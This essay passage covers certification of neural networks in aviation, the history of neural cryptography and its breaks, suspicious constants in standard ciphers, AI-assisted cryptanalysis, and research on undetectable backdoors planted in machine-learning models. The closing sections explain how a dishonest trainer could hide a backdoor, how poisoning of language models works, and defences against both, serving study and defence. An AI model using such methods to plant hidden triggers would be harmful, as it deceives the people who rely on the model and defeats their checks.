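The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a process that EASA developed with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software. It adds several steps to the usual sequence of writing requirements, building a system and testing it:

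1. Collect and label data that match the requirements, with separate sets for training and testing.
2. Choose the measures of success and the types of network to try before training starts.
3. Train the candidates and select one.
4. Test the selected network on data kept apart from training, and study where it fails.
5. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, and check that it still performs as required.
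6. Check independently that the team used the right data correctly throughout.

The fifth step addresses the concern about rounding, which arises because the aircraft's computer usually differs from the one used for training. None of the steps requires engineers to state how the network reaches its answers.

EASA treats explainability as a separate part of trustworthy AI. Its March 2024 guidance distinguishes explanations for engineers and accident investigators from those for crews who have to act on a system's output. Cima and colleagues, whose report is advisory rather than binding, set out to identify gaps in learning assurance that explanation methods could fill, "if any", which left open the possibility that engineers could do without such methods. A crew member supervising a drone may need to know which aircraft caused an alert, but that doesn't require explaining the network's weights.

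SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft between August and mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration that August, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. It is uncertain whether the standard has been published. EUROCAE also plans supporting documents for June 2027, including one on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

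*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, by NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), lists evidence to help the US regulator and the standards groups. It concentrates on networks that learn from correct examples and stop learning before they enter service. The ACAS Xu networks are of this kind, so the research on them shows what some of the evidence might look like.

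| Evidence on NASA's list | Example from the ACAS Xu research |
|---|---|
| Requirements, safety limits and operating conditions | Ten properties covering selected situations |
| The network's design, complexity and performance | A published structure, and 90–94% agreement with the training table on turns |
| Performance during training, after training and after conversion for the aircraft's computer | Simulated encounters, plus speed tests on five computers that did not measure accuracy |
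| Behaviour as part of the larger system | A closed-loop analysis that found collisions |
| Verification of all the above, including formal methods | Proofs for 139 of 186 checks |

Agogino and colleagues include formal methods but do not require an explanation of the network's mechanism. They do not say how much evidence would be enough, or how that amount should depend on the danger of a failure. Testing alone cannot show failure rates as low as the most critical aircraft systems need. A manufacturer would therefore have to agree with the regulator on which properties to prove and how much of each encounter the proofs must cover.

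## Ciphers learned by neural networks

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Unlike an aircraft system, which has to cope with pilots and weather, a cipher has to withstand people who deliberately look for ways to make it fail. Researchers have tried to use neural networks for encryption in two different ways. In a 2002 proposal, two networks produced a secret key by training on each other's outputs. In a 2016 experiment, training produced the cipher itself.

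### Two networks that agree on a key

Most ciphers need both partners to hold the same secret key, and the partners may have to agree on it over a line that others can hear. The usual methods, such as Diffie-Hellman key exchange, rely on problems in number theory that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Kanter, Kinzel and Kanter (2001) proposed a method that uses no number theory in *Secure exchange of information by synchronization of neural networks*, which a physics journal published in January 2002.

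Each partner starts with a small network of three units, whose secret random weights are whole numbers from −3 to 3. The partners then repeat these steps:

1. Both networks take the same random inputs, which are public.
2. Each unit outputs 1 or −1, depending on the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs.
3. Each partner multiplies the three outputs together and announces the result, a single bit.
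4. The partners compare the two bits. Depending on whether they match, the partners either do nothing or shift the weights of some units by one, never past the limits.

In the original version, the partners adjust their weights when the bits differ and end up with exactly opposite weights. In most later papers, the partners adjust when the bits match and end up with identical weights. The final weights serve as the key.

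The limits make the partners' weights converge. Suppose one partner has a weight of 1, the other's corresponding weight is 3, and an update would raise both by one. The first moves to 2, while the second stays at 3 because it is already at the limit. Another such update brings the first to 3, and from then on the two move together. An eavesdropper sees the inputs and the announced bits but doesn't know which units moved, because four different combinations of three outputs give the same product.

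In simulations, large networks needed to exchange only about 400 bits. Kanter and colleagues tested the method against an eavesdropper with an identical network, which they assumed was the most effective attack. With 101 inputs to each unit, the eavesdropper took about 125 times as long as the partners. Even an eavesdropper that began with all but one of each unit's weights correct usually drifted away from them. The researchers acknowledged having no mathematical proof, but wrote in their abstract that an opponent "has no chance to decrypt the secret message".

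### Three breaks within a year

The cryptographers Klimov, Mityagin and Shamir, in *Analysis of Neural Cryptography*, broke the scheme in three different ways and called it "completely insecure". Their paper was circulating on a cryptography mailing list by 23 May 2002. They tested the recommended settings:

- The first attack found one partner's weights in more than half of the tests before the partners had fully agreed.
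- The second used 100 separate attempts, and the chance that at least one would beat the partners was over 90%.
- The third usually identified the final weights by the time the partners stopped.

They also explained why the identical network had failed. The partners skip any round in which their bits don't match, so they mostly adjust their weights when their units agree. The eavesdropper can't make them skip a round that would lead its own network astray. In a simplified version with two units, suppose each unit matches its counterpart 80% of the time. When the partners adjust their weights, each pair of their units agrees with probability 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%, but the eavesdropper's unit still agrees only 80% of the time. This gives the partners an advantage over an eavesdropper that simply runs an identical network, which none of the three successful attackers did.

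Kanter and colleagues' second piece of evidence was that nobody can work out the weights of a similar network with fixed weights from fewer than a certain number of outputs. Klimov and colleagues replied that an attacker needs the final weights, not the initial ones. In the example with one weight, enough pushes in the same direction take every starting value to 3, so an attacker can't recover the starting value but knows the final one.

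Here, understanding the mechanism helped the attackers. The rules were short and public, and the analysis that explained why the partners converged also showed that they had little protection against an attacker who did more than imitate them.

### Attempts to strengthen it

The scheme's supporters first proposed allowing a wider range of weights. If *L* is the largest weight, the time the partners need grows with *L*², while the success rate of the best attack then known fell exponentially. In *Cooperating Attackers in Neural Cryptography*, Shacham, Klein and colleagues then found an attack that succeeded about half the time however large they made *L*. Ido Kanter and Wolfgang Kinzel, who co-wrote the paper, were two of the scheme's inventors.

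More variants followed. *Neural cryptography with queries* replaced the random inputs with ones that the partners chose, and claimed security against the attacks known at the time. In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Synchronization and Cryptography* (2007), Andreas Ruttor conceded that a clever attack might break the scheme completely, but said that every cipher runs this risk except the one-time pad, which combines each bit of the message with its own random key bit that is never reused. Ruttor is right that standard ciphers also lack a complete proof of security, but they have survived years of attempts by outside experts to break their published designs, whereas the neural scheme survived for a few months.

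Ruttor later helped to break one of the variants, whose designers had reported in 2010 that attackers succeeded at most once in 100,000 attempts. Seoane and Ruttor (2011), in *Successful attack on permutation-parity-machine-based neural cryptography*, used a different attack, which succeeded more than 80% of the time in nearly all the usual settings and every time in many of them. Larger networks didn't help, because each extra input per unit added about half a round to the partners' average time but only an eighth of a round to the attacker's.

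Seoane and Ruttor still maintained that attacks on the original type of network become exponentially harder as *L* grows. This is hard to reconcile with the attack by Shacham and colleagues, whose success didn't fall. Seoane and Ruttor also noted that nobody had yet tried an attack like theirs on later versions of the original scheme.

Researchers have continued to refine the protocol. In *Synchronization of Tree Parity Machines using non-binary input vectors*, Stypiński and Niemiec (2021) let the inputs take more than two values, so that the partners synchronize sooner and reveal fewer bits. They count this as an improvement in security. An eavesdropper then has less to work with, but the 2002 attacks succeeded because they made better use of the bits than the designers had expected.

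### Alice, Bob and Eve

In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) assumed a shared key and asked whether neural networks could learn to use it. They trained three networks, named Alice, Bob and Eve after the usual characters in cryptography. Alice takes a message and a key and outputs a list of numbers between −1 and 1. Bob and Eve each output a guess at the message, Bob from the list and the key, and Eve from the list alone. Each message was random and had a new random key of the same length, which was 16, 32 or 64 bits.

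The program trained Alice and Bob on one batch of examples, then Eve on two, and repeated this many thousands of times. Eve's score was simply the number of bits it got wrong. For messages of *N* bits, Alice and Bob had to reduce Bob's error together with a penalty for leaks:

((*N*/2 − Eve's error) / (*N*/2))²

The penalty is zero when Eve gets half the bits wrong, as it would by guessing. Rewarding Alice and Bob for making Eve get every bit wrong would have been a mistake, because Eve could then flip all its answers and read the message. Because of the squaring, small leaks add little to the penalty. With 16-bit messages, an Eve that gets six bits wrong instead of eight adds only 0.06. Abadi and Andersen acknowledged that, as a result, their trained networks usually let Eve do slightly better than guessing.

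In one successful 16-bit run, Bob began to recover Alice's messages, and Eve's guesses improved too. After about 10,000 steps, Alice and Bob's code changed in ways that Eve could not adapt to, and by about step 15,000 Alice and Bob had roughly met their targets.

Abadi and Andersen made 20 such runs. In six, Bob never became accurate enough or Eve never got more than 7.3 bits wrong. For each of the other 14, they froze Alice and Bob and trained five new Eves from scratch. The new Eves got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, averaging 6.1. They counted a run as a success if Bob's error was at most 0.05 bits and Eve still got at least six bits wrong. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded.

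Even the successful runs leaked information by cryptographic standards. A one-time pad would have left every Eve with eight wrong bits on average. The networks could have used one, because each message came with a fresh random key of the same length, but they learned a different method. In the run the researchers examined, changing one bit of the key substantially changed three to six of the 16 numbers in the output, whereas in a one-time pad it would change exactly one. The researchers did not work out the whole method.

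They also tried a public-key version, in which anyone can encrypt but only Bob can decrypt. In most runs, a retrained Eve read the messages nearly as well as Bob. One run resisted five new Eves, but after Alice and Bob had trained further, Eve could read their messages. The researchers thought the networks had most likely arrived at "security by obscurity" by chance.

Abadi and Andersen claimed only that networks can learn to protect information from other networks. They wrote that their approach gives "much weaker guarantees" than conventional cryptography, and suggested using it inside a larger network, for example to keep one component from using private facts about a person. In *Google researchers build networks that invent their own encryption*, the Christian Science Monitor asked readers to imagine a security system "to which no humans have a key", although people supplied every key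 in the experiment.

### What cryptographers made of it

Within days, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Teaching a Neural Network to Encrypt* (2016) that "the algorithm isn't any good". He called it a perfect example of Schneier's Law, which holds that anyone can design a cipher they themselves cannot break.

Coutinho, de Oliveira Albuquerque and colleagues tested the training method on a network simple enough to interpret (*Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, 2018). After they rounded its weights, each number in the output was a plain combination of message bits and key bits. The network could represent a one-time pad but was not constrained to do so. They trained it with 4-, 8- and 16-bit keys under three conditions.

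| Opponent during training | Trials | Bob reads every message | Cipher is a one-time pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Eve, as in the 2016 experiment | 60 | 49 | 4 |
| A stronger Eve | 60 | 59 | 58 |

One cipher from the second condition hid two different message bits with the same key bit, so anyone who compared the two results could tell whether the message bits were equal. Eve had missed this leak, which is serious in real messages, where some patterns are much more common than others. The training messages were random, so knowing that two bits were equal couldn't improve Eve's average score, because a guess would get either both right or both wrong, and training therefore did not penalize the leak.

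The stronger Eve chose two messages, saw one in encrypted form, and had to decide which one it was. Cryptographers use a similar test to define security, and Abadi and Andersen had mentioned it as a possible alternative. The test exposes any repeated use of a key bit, and training against this Eve led nearly every run to the one-time pad. The team knew these ciphers were secure because it could read them and recognise the one-time pad, which Claude Shannon had proved secure in 1949, and not because the stronger Eve failed to break them.

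The learned one-time pad also offers users nothing new, since a programmer can write the same cipher in a line or two of code. In practice, people need a cipher that protects a long message with a short key, and Coutinho and colleagues left open whether a network can learn one. They advised against using neural networks for encryption in real systems.

### One opponent and all feasible attackers

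Cryptographers call a cipher secure when

chance that *E* succeeds ≤ chance of success by guessing + ε

for every feasible attacker *E*, where ε is negligibly small and "feasible" rules out attacks that would need an absurd amount of computing. Training provides evidence about a single *E*. It may not even find the best weights for that one network, as the retrained Eves showed when they beat the opponents that Alice and Bob had learned to resist. A network of a different shape might do better still, and so might a mathematician. Eve could also only listen, while real attackers may alter messages or get the sender to encrypt text of their choosing. Coutinho and colleagues concluded that resisting another neural network "means nothing in terms of real security".

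For a codec or a congestion controller, a long run of successful tests is evidence that it will work under similar conditions. But a cipher faces attackers who choose inputs and methods because nobody tested them, and once one person publishes a break, everyone can use it. The success rate of attacks on the 2010 variant rose from one in 100,000 to over 80% without any change to the design.

Trained networks have also been weak codebreakers, so withstanding an attack by one is weaker evidence that a cipher is secure. The March 2026 review *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* reports that they have had some success against deliberately weakened ciphers, but that their methods don't extend to the full versions. AI models have since begun to analyse ciphers much as human experts do, but an Eve that only learns from examples does not.

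Anyone with the file for a learned cipher can write the network out as one long formula with every coefficient in view, and a competent cryptanalyst would probably break the cipher. Some people therefore see nothing mysterious about it, but neither fact helps anyone who wants to rely on it. Cryptographers already assume that an attacker has the complete design and lacks only the key, so a visible formula adds no protection. A formula is valuable because experts can study it, but studying it takes more than seeing the coefficients. Abadi and Andersen had every weight of their own networks and still could not state the method, whereas Coutinho and colleagues could spot a reused key bit because each output of their network was a short expression.

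### Products and recent proposals

There is no sign that any product or standard uses a learned cipher. *Weight Equalization Algorithm for Tree Parity Machines* (2024) cites a chip design for the 2002 type of neural key exchange and a study of its use in electricity grids. Both are research, and the chip design is the closest to hardware. The paper also cites two official documents on key agreement, which both describe mathematical methods that people designed. *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Different Network Security Concepts* (2025), a review, still includes neural key exchange among the techniques for securing networks.

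Newer proposals tend to combine a learned component with a conventional one. *Shuffling for Semantic Secrecy* (2025) uses shuffling to hide the transmissions of networks that send the meaning of a text or image instead of its exact bits. Alice and Bob pick the shuffling key from a shared codebook, using ordinary Diffie-Hellman to agree on the entry. In the text experiment, Eve's network has the same structure as Bob's, so the experiment again measures resistance to one familiar kind of opponent.

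*Dense auto-hetero associative memories applied to noisy communication channels* (September 2026) describes a proof of concept in which each word, space or punctuation mark corresponds to three stored patterns. The sender mixes the three, covers the mixture with a pseudorandom mask and transmits it. The receiver removes the mask, and a network separates the patterns even if noise has damaged the signal. The sender and receiver must share the patterns, the network's weights and the seed for the mask in advance. The resistance to noise could be useful, but the network's contribution to secrecy is doubtful. A good pseudorandom mask can hide a message by itself, as it does in ordinary stream ciphers, so an attacker's failure to break the whole system would be little evidence that the network adds secrecy.

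## Unexplained constants in standard ciphers

Some of the ciphers that protect bank transfers and web traffic contain fixed numbers that nobody outside the design team could explain. A cipher uses these constants to scramble the message and the key together. Many different values may seem to work equally well, so a dishonest designer could pick ones that conceal a weakness. Cryptographers therefore ask who chose the numbers and how, and the same question applies to the weights of a neural network.

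### Numbers with nothing to hide

The assumption that an attacker lacks only the key, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, goes back to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured a description of it. Users can replace a leaked key in moments but may need years to replace a leaked design. A public design also lets outsiders look for weaknesses before criminals exploit them.

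Publishing a design reveals its constants but not how the designer chose them. Many designers therefore derive their constants from familiar mathematics by a short calculation. Cryptographers call these "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers", after the magician's gesture. For example, SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, takes its eight starting values from the square roots of the first eight prime numbers. The square root of 2 is 1.41421356…, and multiplying the part after the decimal point by 2³² and rounding down gives the first value, 1,779,033,703. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes as well as making them, designed SHA-256, but anyone can recompute this number without having to trust the agency.

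A recipe for constants limits the designer's freedom but doesn't remove it. A designer could try the square root of 2, then π, then e, each with several ways of rounding, and publish the first combination that produces a secret flaw. In 2014 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues demonstrated how much freedom remains by using respectable-looking recipes to produce constants that contained the string "BADA55".

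### The DES tables

IBM developed DES in the early 1970s after a bank asked it to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer. DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key, in 16 rounds. Each round uses eight tables, called S-boxes, which contain 512 numbers in total and replace six bits with four. Without them, every output bit would be a simple sum of message and key bits, and the cipher would be easy to break.

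The US government published the Data Encryption Standard's substitution tables in 1975, but neither it nor IBM explained how they had been chosen. The NSA had advised IBM, and critics, including Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, suspected the agency had planted a weakness. IBM's designers gave conflicting accounts. Alan Konheim said IBM had sent the tables to Washington and received different ones back, while Walter Tuchman insisted the NSA had not dictated "a single wire". A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the agency had helped indirectly with the tables but had not tampered with the design.

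Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new attack, differential cryptanalysis, which studies how a difference between two messages carries through a cipher. DES resisted it far better than it would have with random tables. Coppersmith, who had helped design the tables, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM had known of the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it.

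One of IBM's rules limits how well an attacker can predict the difference between two of a table's outputs from the difference between the inputs. For any given input difference, the table's 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs, and no more than eight of those pairs may produce the same output difference. A prediction is therefore correct at each table with a probability of at most one in four. Other rules make the difference pass through an average of at least 1.6 tables a round, or about 19 over the 12 rounds an attacker has to predict. If the tables behave independently, the prediction is correct at all of them with a probability of at most (1/4)¹⁹, or about one in 275 billion.

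Biham and Shamir's best attack needed the victim's machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. At a million messages a second, this would take five years. IBM kept its design rules secret after talks with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and ended the US lead over other countries. De Meyer and Vaudenay point out in *DES S-box Generator* that the DES algorithm was public throughout.

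The suspicion about the tables was reasonable but wrong. Outsiders worked out several of the design rules by studying the tables, but could not be sure they had found them all. The serious weakness was the short key, whose length was public. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency wanted a 48-bit key and IBM a 64-bit one, and they settled on 56. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another. IBM's secret design rules also protected DES well only against attacks its team had considered. Linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui used to break DES experimentally in 1994, needed less data than the differential attack.

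### Dual_EC_DRBG

Ciphers need random numbers for their keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, used two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve. For any two such points there is a number *d* for which

*P* = *dQ*

and nobody has published a practical way to calculate *d* from the points. But someone who picks *d* first can easily produce a matching pair. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that a person who knew *d* would need only about 32 bytes of the generator's output to predict everything it produced afterwards. They did not accuse anyone of knowing it.

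NIST's document did not explain where *Q* came from. It let users generate their own points, but a product had to use the published ones to gain official certification. In a 2004 email that NIST later released, a member of the drafting group wrote that the NSA had blocked a proposal to generate *Q* openly. In 2005 two employees of the Canadian company Certicom applied for a patent covering both the use of such a link between points to recover keys and ways to prevent it.

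The generator was also much slower than the alternatives, but the security company RSA had made it the default in one of its products. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST advised against using the generator that month and removed it from its draft recommendations in April 2014. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

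Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA knows *d*. Juniper Networks used the generator in its firewalls with its own *Q*. In 2012 an intruder replaced that *Q* in Juniper's code, and anyone who knew the *d* matching the new *Q* could have read traffic that customers believed was private. Juniper did not disclose the intrusion until December 2015.

Testing the generator's output could not have shown whether anyone knew *d*, because the output looks much the same either way. Like the critics of DES, cryptographers in 2007 could see the constants but not the reasons for choosing them, and they knew the NSA had helped with the design. The constants in DES had strengthened the cipher, but those in the generator were probably chosen to weaken it. NIST could easily have removed the doubt by deriving *Q* with a public procedure. Its failure to do so was reason enough to reject the generator in 2007,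 even without proof of bad intent.

### Streebog and Kuznyechik

Russia's standard hash function, Streebog (2012), and its standard cipher, Kuznyechik (2015), share a table that rearranges the numbers from 0 to 255. The designers said they found it by randomly searching for a table with good properties. In 2016 Alex Biryukov, Léo Perrin and Aleksei Udovenko found that simple algebra could reproduce it. In 2019 Perrin found a neater structure in the table: it maps one regular division of the 256 numbers onto another.

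Anyone who looks hard enough can find a pattern in any table, so the strength of this evidence depends on how short the description is. There are about 2¹⁶⁸⁴ ways to rearrange 256 numbers, and specifying a typical one takes about 1,684 bits. Perrin's family has so few members that fewer than 100 bits can specify any of them. A random search would have less than a one in 2¹⁵⁰⁰ chance of landing in the family.

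Perrin found no way to use this structure to break either design, and the designers maintained that they had built in no secret structure. Designers often use algebra openly to make a table stronger or faster. AES, the cipher that replaced DES, has a table with a published algebraic origin, and that table resists differential cryptanalysis better than the Russian one. For a given input difference, at most four of the 256 inputs to the AES table produce the same output difference, compared with eight for the Russian table. The Russian designers therefore seem to have given up some strength for a structure they did not acknowledge.

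In this case outsiders had an explanation, that the table was chosen at random, but it was almost certainly false. They could test it only because there are definite expectations for what a random table should look like. A designer who had really searched at random could have published the program and its starting value, so that anyone could run it and get the same table.

### What NIST asks of designers

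NIST chose AES through an open competition from 1997 to 2000, in which researchers tried to break one another's proposals. It later used the same approach for hash functions and for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. NIST's 2016 call for post-quantum designs asked each team for:

- a complete specification, with reasons for the important design decisions
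- the origin of every constant and table, to help rule out backdoors
- the expected level of security, with arguments for it and the cost of known attacks
- working code and test values

A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that only its maker can use. The documents submitted with a candidate algorithm resemble an assurance case, but other experts mainly use them to decide where to start attacking. NIST then allows years for the attacks. SIKE, one of the candidates, lasted nearly five years before researchers broke it completely in 2022. Their attack took about an hour on an ordinary computer.

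Years of failed attacks on a cryptographic scheme do not put an upper limit on its failure rate the way hours of operation without failure do for a machine. The attack that broke SIKE, for example, would have worked just as well on the day its designers submitted it.

### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) credits it to an international team that includes the cryptographer Léo Ducas. HAWK reached the third round of NIST's 2022 call for more post-quantum signature schemes. Its designers explained their design choices in full, and nobody accused them of hiding anything.

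Two rounds of expert review over two years had not revealed a serious flaw in HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The attack halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, it reduces the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million.

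Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and no product used HAWK. Doubling the key size would restore the original security but remove much of the scheme's appeal. According to PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

NIST's process worked as intended, because somebody found the flaw in HAWK before anyone relied on the scheme. But the flaw shows that a full explanation and two years of review are weaker evidence of security than they seemed. Time under review was always a rough measure of effort, since the few people with the skills for this work divide their time among many designs. A model can now do a great deal of this work in a few days, so how hard people and machines have tried to break a design is a better measure than how long it has been public.

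That is difficult to measure too. In separate work on AES, the same model at first stopped, and its output stated that there was nothing easy to find. After a researcher prompted it to look for new ideas, it found a 200- to 800-fold speedup of the best attack on a weakened version with seven rounds instead of the usual ten. The attack remains impractical, but if the researcher had accepted the first answer, it would have looked like evidence that AES is strong.

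People also have to check what the model finds. Anyone can confirm the HAWK attack by running it, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) judged the two results to be very different in quality. Anthropic expects checking, rather than discovery, to become the bottleneck in academic cryptography.

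### Review and disclosure in December 2026

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, a month before publishing it. Advance notice is normal practice and gives the people affected time to respond, but it is harder to give when the affected system is used everywhere.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They defended the research by arguing that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". They had reported the findings to the US government and restricted access to them, and said they would not publish their methods.

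Shafi Goldwasser (2026) made a similar argument the day before in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner whose company sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, also stressed that preparing for quantum computers is urgent. On 2 December, the NSA had called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete their own moves by mid-2027.

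IBM and the NSA also kept differential cryptanalysis secret, and outsiders took about 16 years to rediscover it. The companies can't count on that long a delay, because other laboratories are building similar models. In the meantime, users have to accept an unexplained warning, partly from the agency that helped discredit Dual_EC_DRBG. The advice is easier to trust than that generator was, because the recommended replacements came from NIST's open competition and don't depend on a constant that the NSA chose in private.

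### Who chose the weights

A network's weights come from training and can't be derived from a short recipe, as the constants in SHA-256 can. Some standards, such as JPEG AI, then fix the weights of some components for everyone. The nearest equivalent of a nothing-up-my-sleeve number would be a training run that others can repeat, with public data, a public program and the same random starting numbers. Even then, differences in how chips round numbers would make it hard to get exactly the same weights.

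The random numbers matter more than they seem to. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a network that approves loans. The bank can measure the network's accuracy on its own records. But the company might keep a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

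They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every feasible test *T*,

|chance that *T* flags a backdoored network − chance that *T* flags an honest one| ≤ ε

where ε is again negligibly small. They prove two main results, which differ in how much the tester can see.

The first applies to any classifier but assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. Such a tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered network and the original disagree. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse) exist. Most cryptography depends on the same assumption. Someone who read the weights might notice the extra machinery but still could not use the backdoor without the key.

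In the second result, the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof covers a simple type of network, with one middle layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed. It assumes that no computer can quickly solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar result for a small ReLU network depends on a different assumption.

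In November 2026, Anthropic published results on cryptography based on lattices with extra structure. According to Goldwasser, these results do not weaken systems based on unstructured lattices, so the assumption behind the 2022 theorem still appears sound.

The theorem shows that a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor in such a network, but it isn't evidence that any particular network has one. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden this way would survive further training, which most networks undergo. The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about small networks. A sound proof that a network never gives certain advice, like those for the ACAS Xu networks, excludes any backdoor that would make it give that advice, whoever trained it.

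Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the key in the lattice-based version gives the company no special power, because a person without it can efficiently find alterations that work even better than the company's own. They describe a stronger backdoor for some deep networks that lets its owner change any input greatly while barely changing the output. The network must start with a fixed layer of random weights that reduces *n* inputs to *m* numbers, and its later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. Even a tester with unlimited computing power gains an advantage of at most about √(*m*/*n*) in detecting the backdoor, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the layer reduces 10,000 inputs to one number, that is about 1%.

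Honest networks of this type contain the same kind of weak spots, but nobody can feasibly find them. A backdoored network differs only in that its maker knows one. Similarly, in Dual_EC_DRBG, *d* exists for any two points, and the danger is that somebody knows it. In both cases, a user cannot tell from the finished numbers whether anybody has this knowledge, and needs evidence about how the numbers were produced.

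An attacker's ability to hide a backdoor also depends on which part of the training they control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studied attackers who can affect a network only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the network a secret trigger from those examples, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the trigger too. In tests on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together, and when the trigger was too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker could not install it either. If a standards group pools its training data, a company that only labels examples is therefore less able to hide a backdoor than the company that runs the training.

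### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest several defences. A customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the company used them to run the agreed program, but producing the proof takes much more work than the training itself. This defence fails if the customer is paying for the company's expertise and the two haven't agreed on a program. The customer could also add noise to each input and average the answers, but a company that knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that still works.

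Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove backdoors without looking for them, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives a wrong answer for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and asks the program for three results:

1. *x* + *u*
2. *y* − *u*
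3. the sum of those two answers, which should equal *x* + *y*

The probability that all three are right is 0.85³, or about 61%. If the user repeats this 101 times with new values of *u* and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls to about 1%. The program adds modulo some fixed *n*, so every input it receives looks random, and a fault that affects only a few chosen inputs is rarely triggered.

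With this method, users need not trust whoever built the network, and they can check the network's average accuracy with a few samples. However, the true answers must follow a pattern of a known kind, such as a straight-line relationship, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Nobody knows such a pattern for photographs, so the method cannot yet clean the weights of an image codec. Even for a straight-line relationship, the basic version magnifies errors. With 100 inputs, the network must be accurate to within 0.0005 on most cases to guarantee an answer within 1. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work for real networks.
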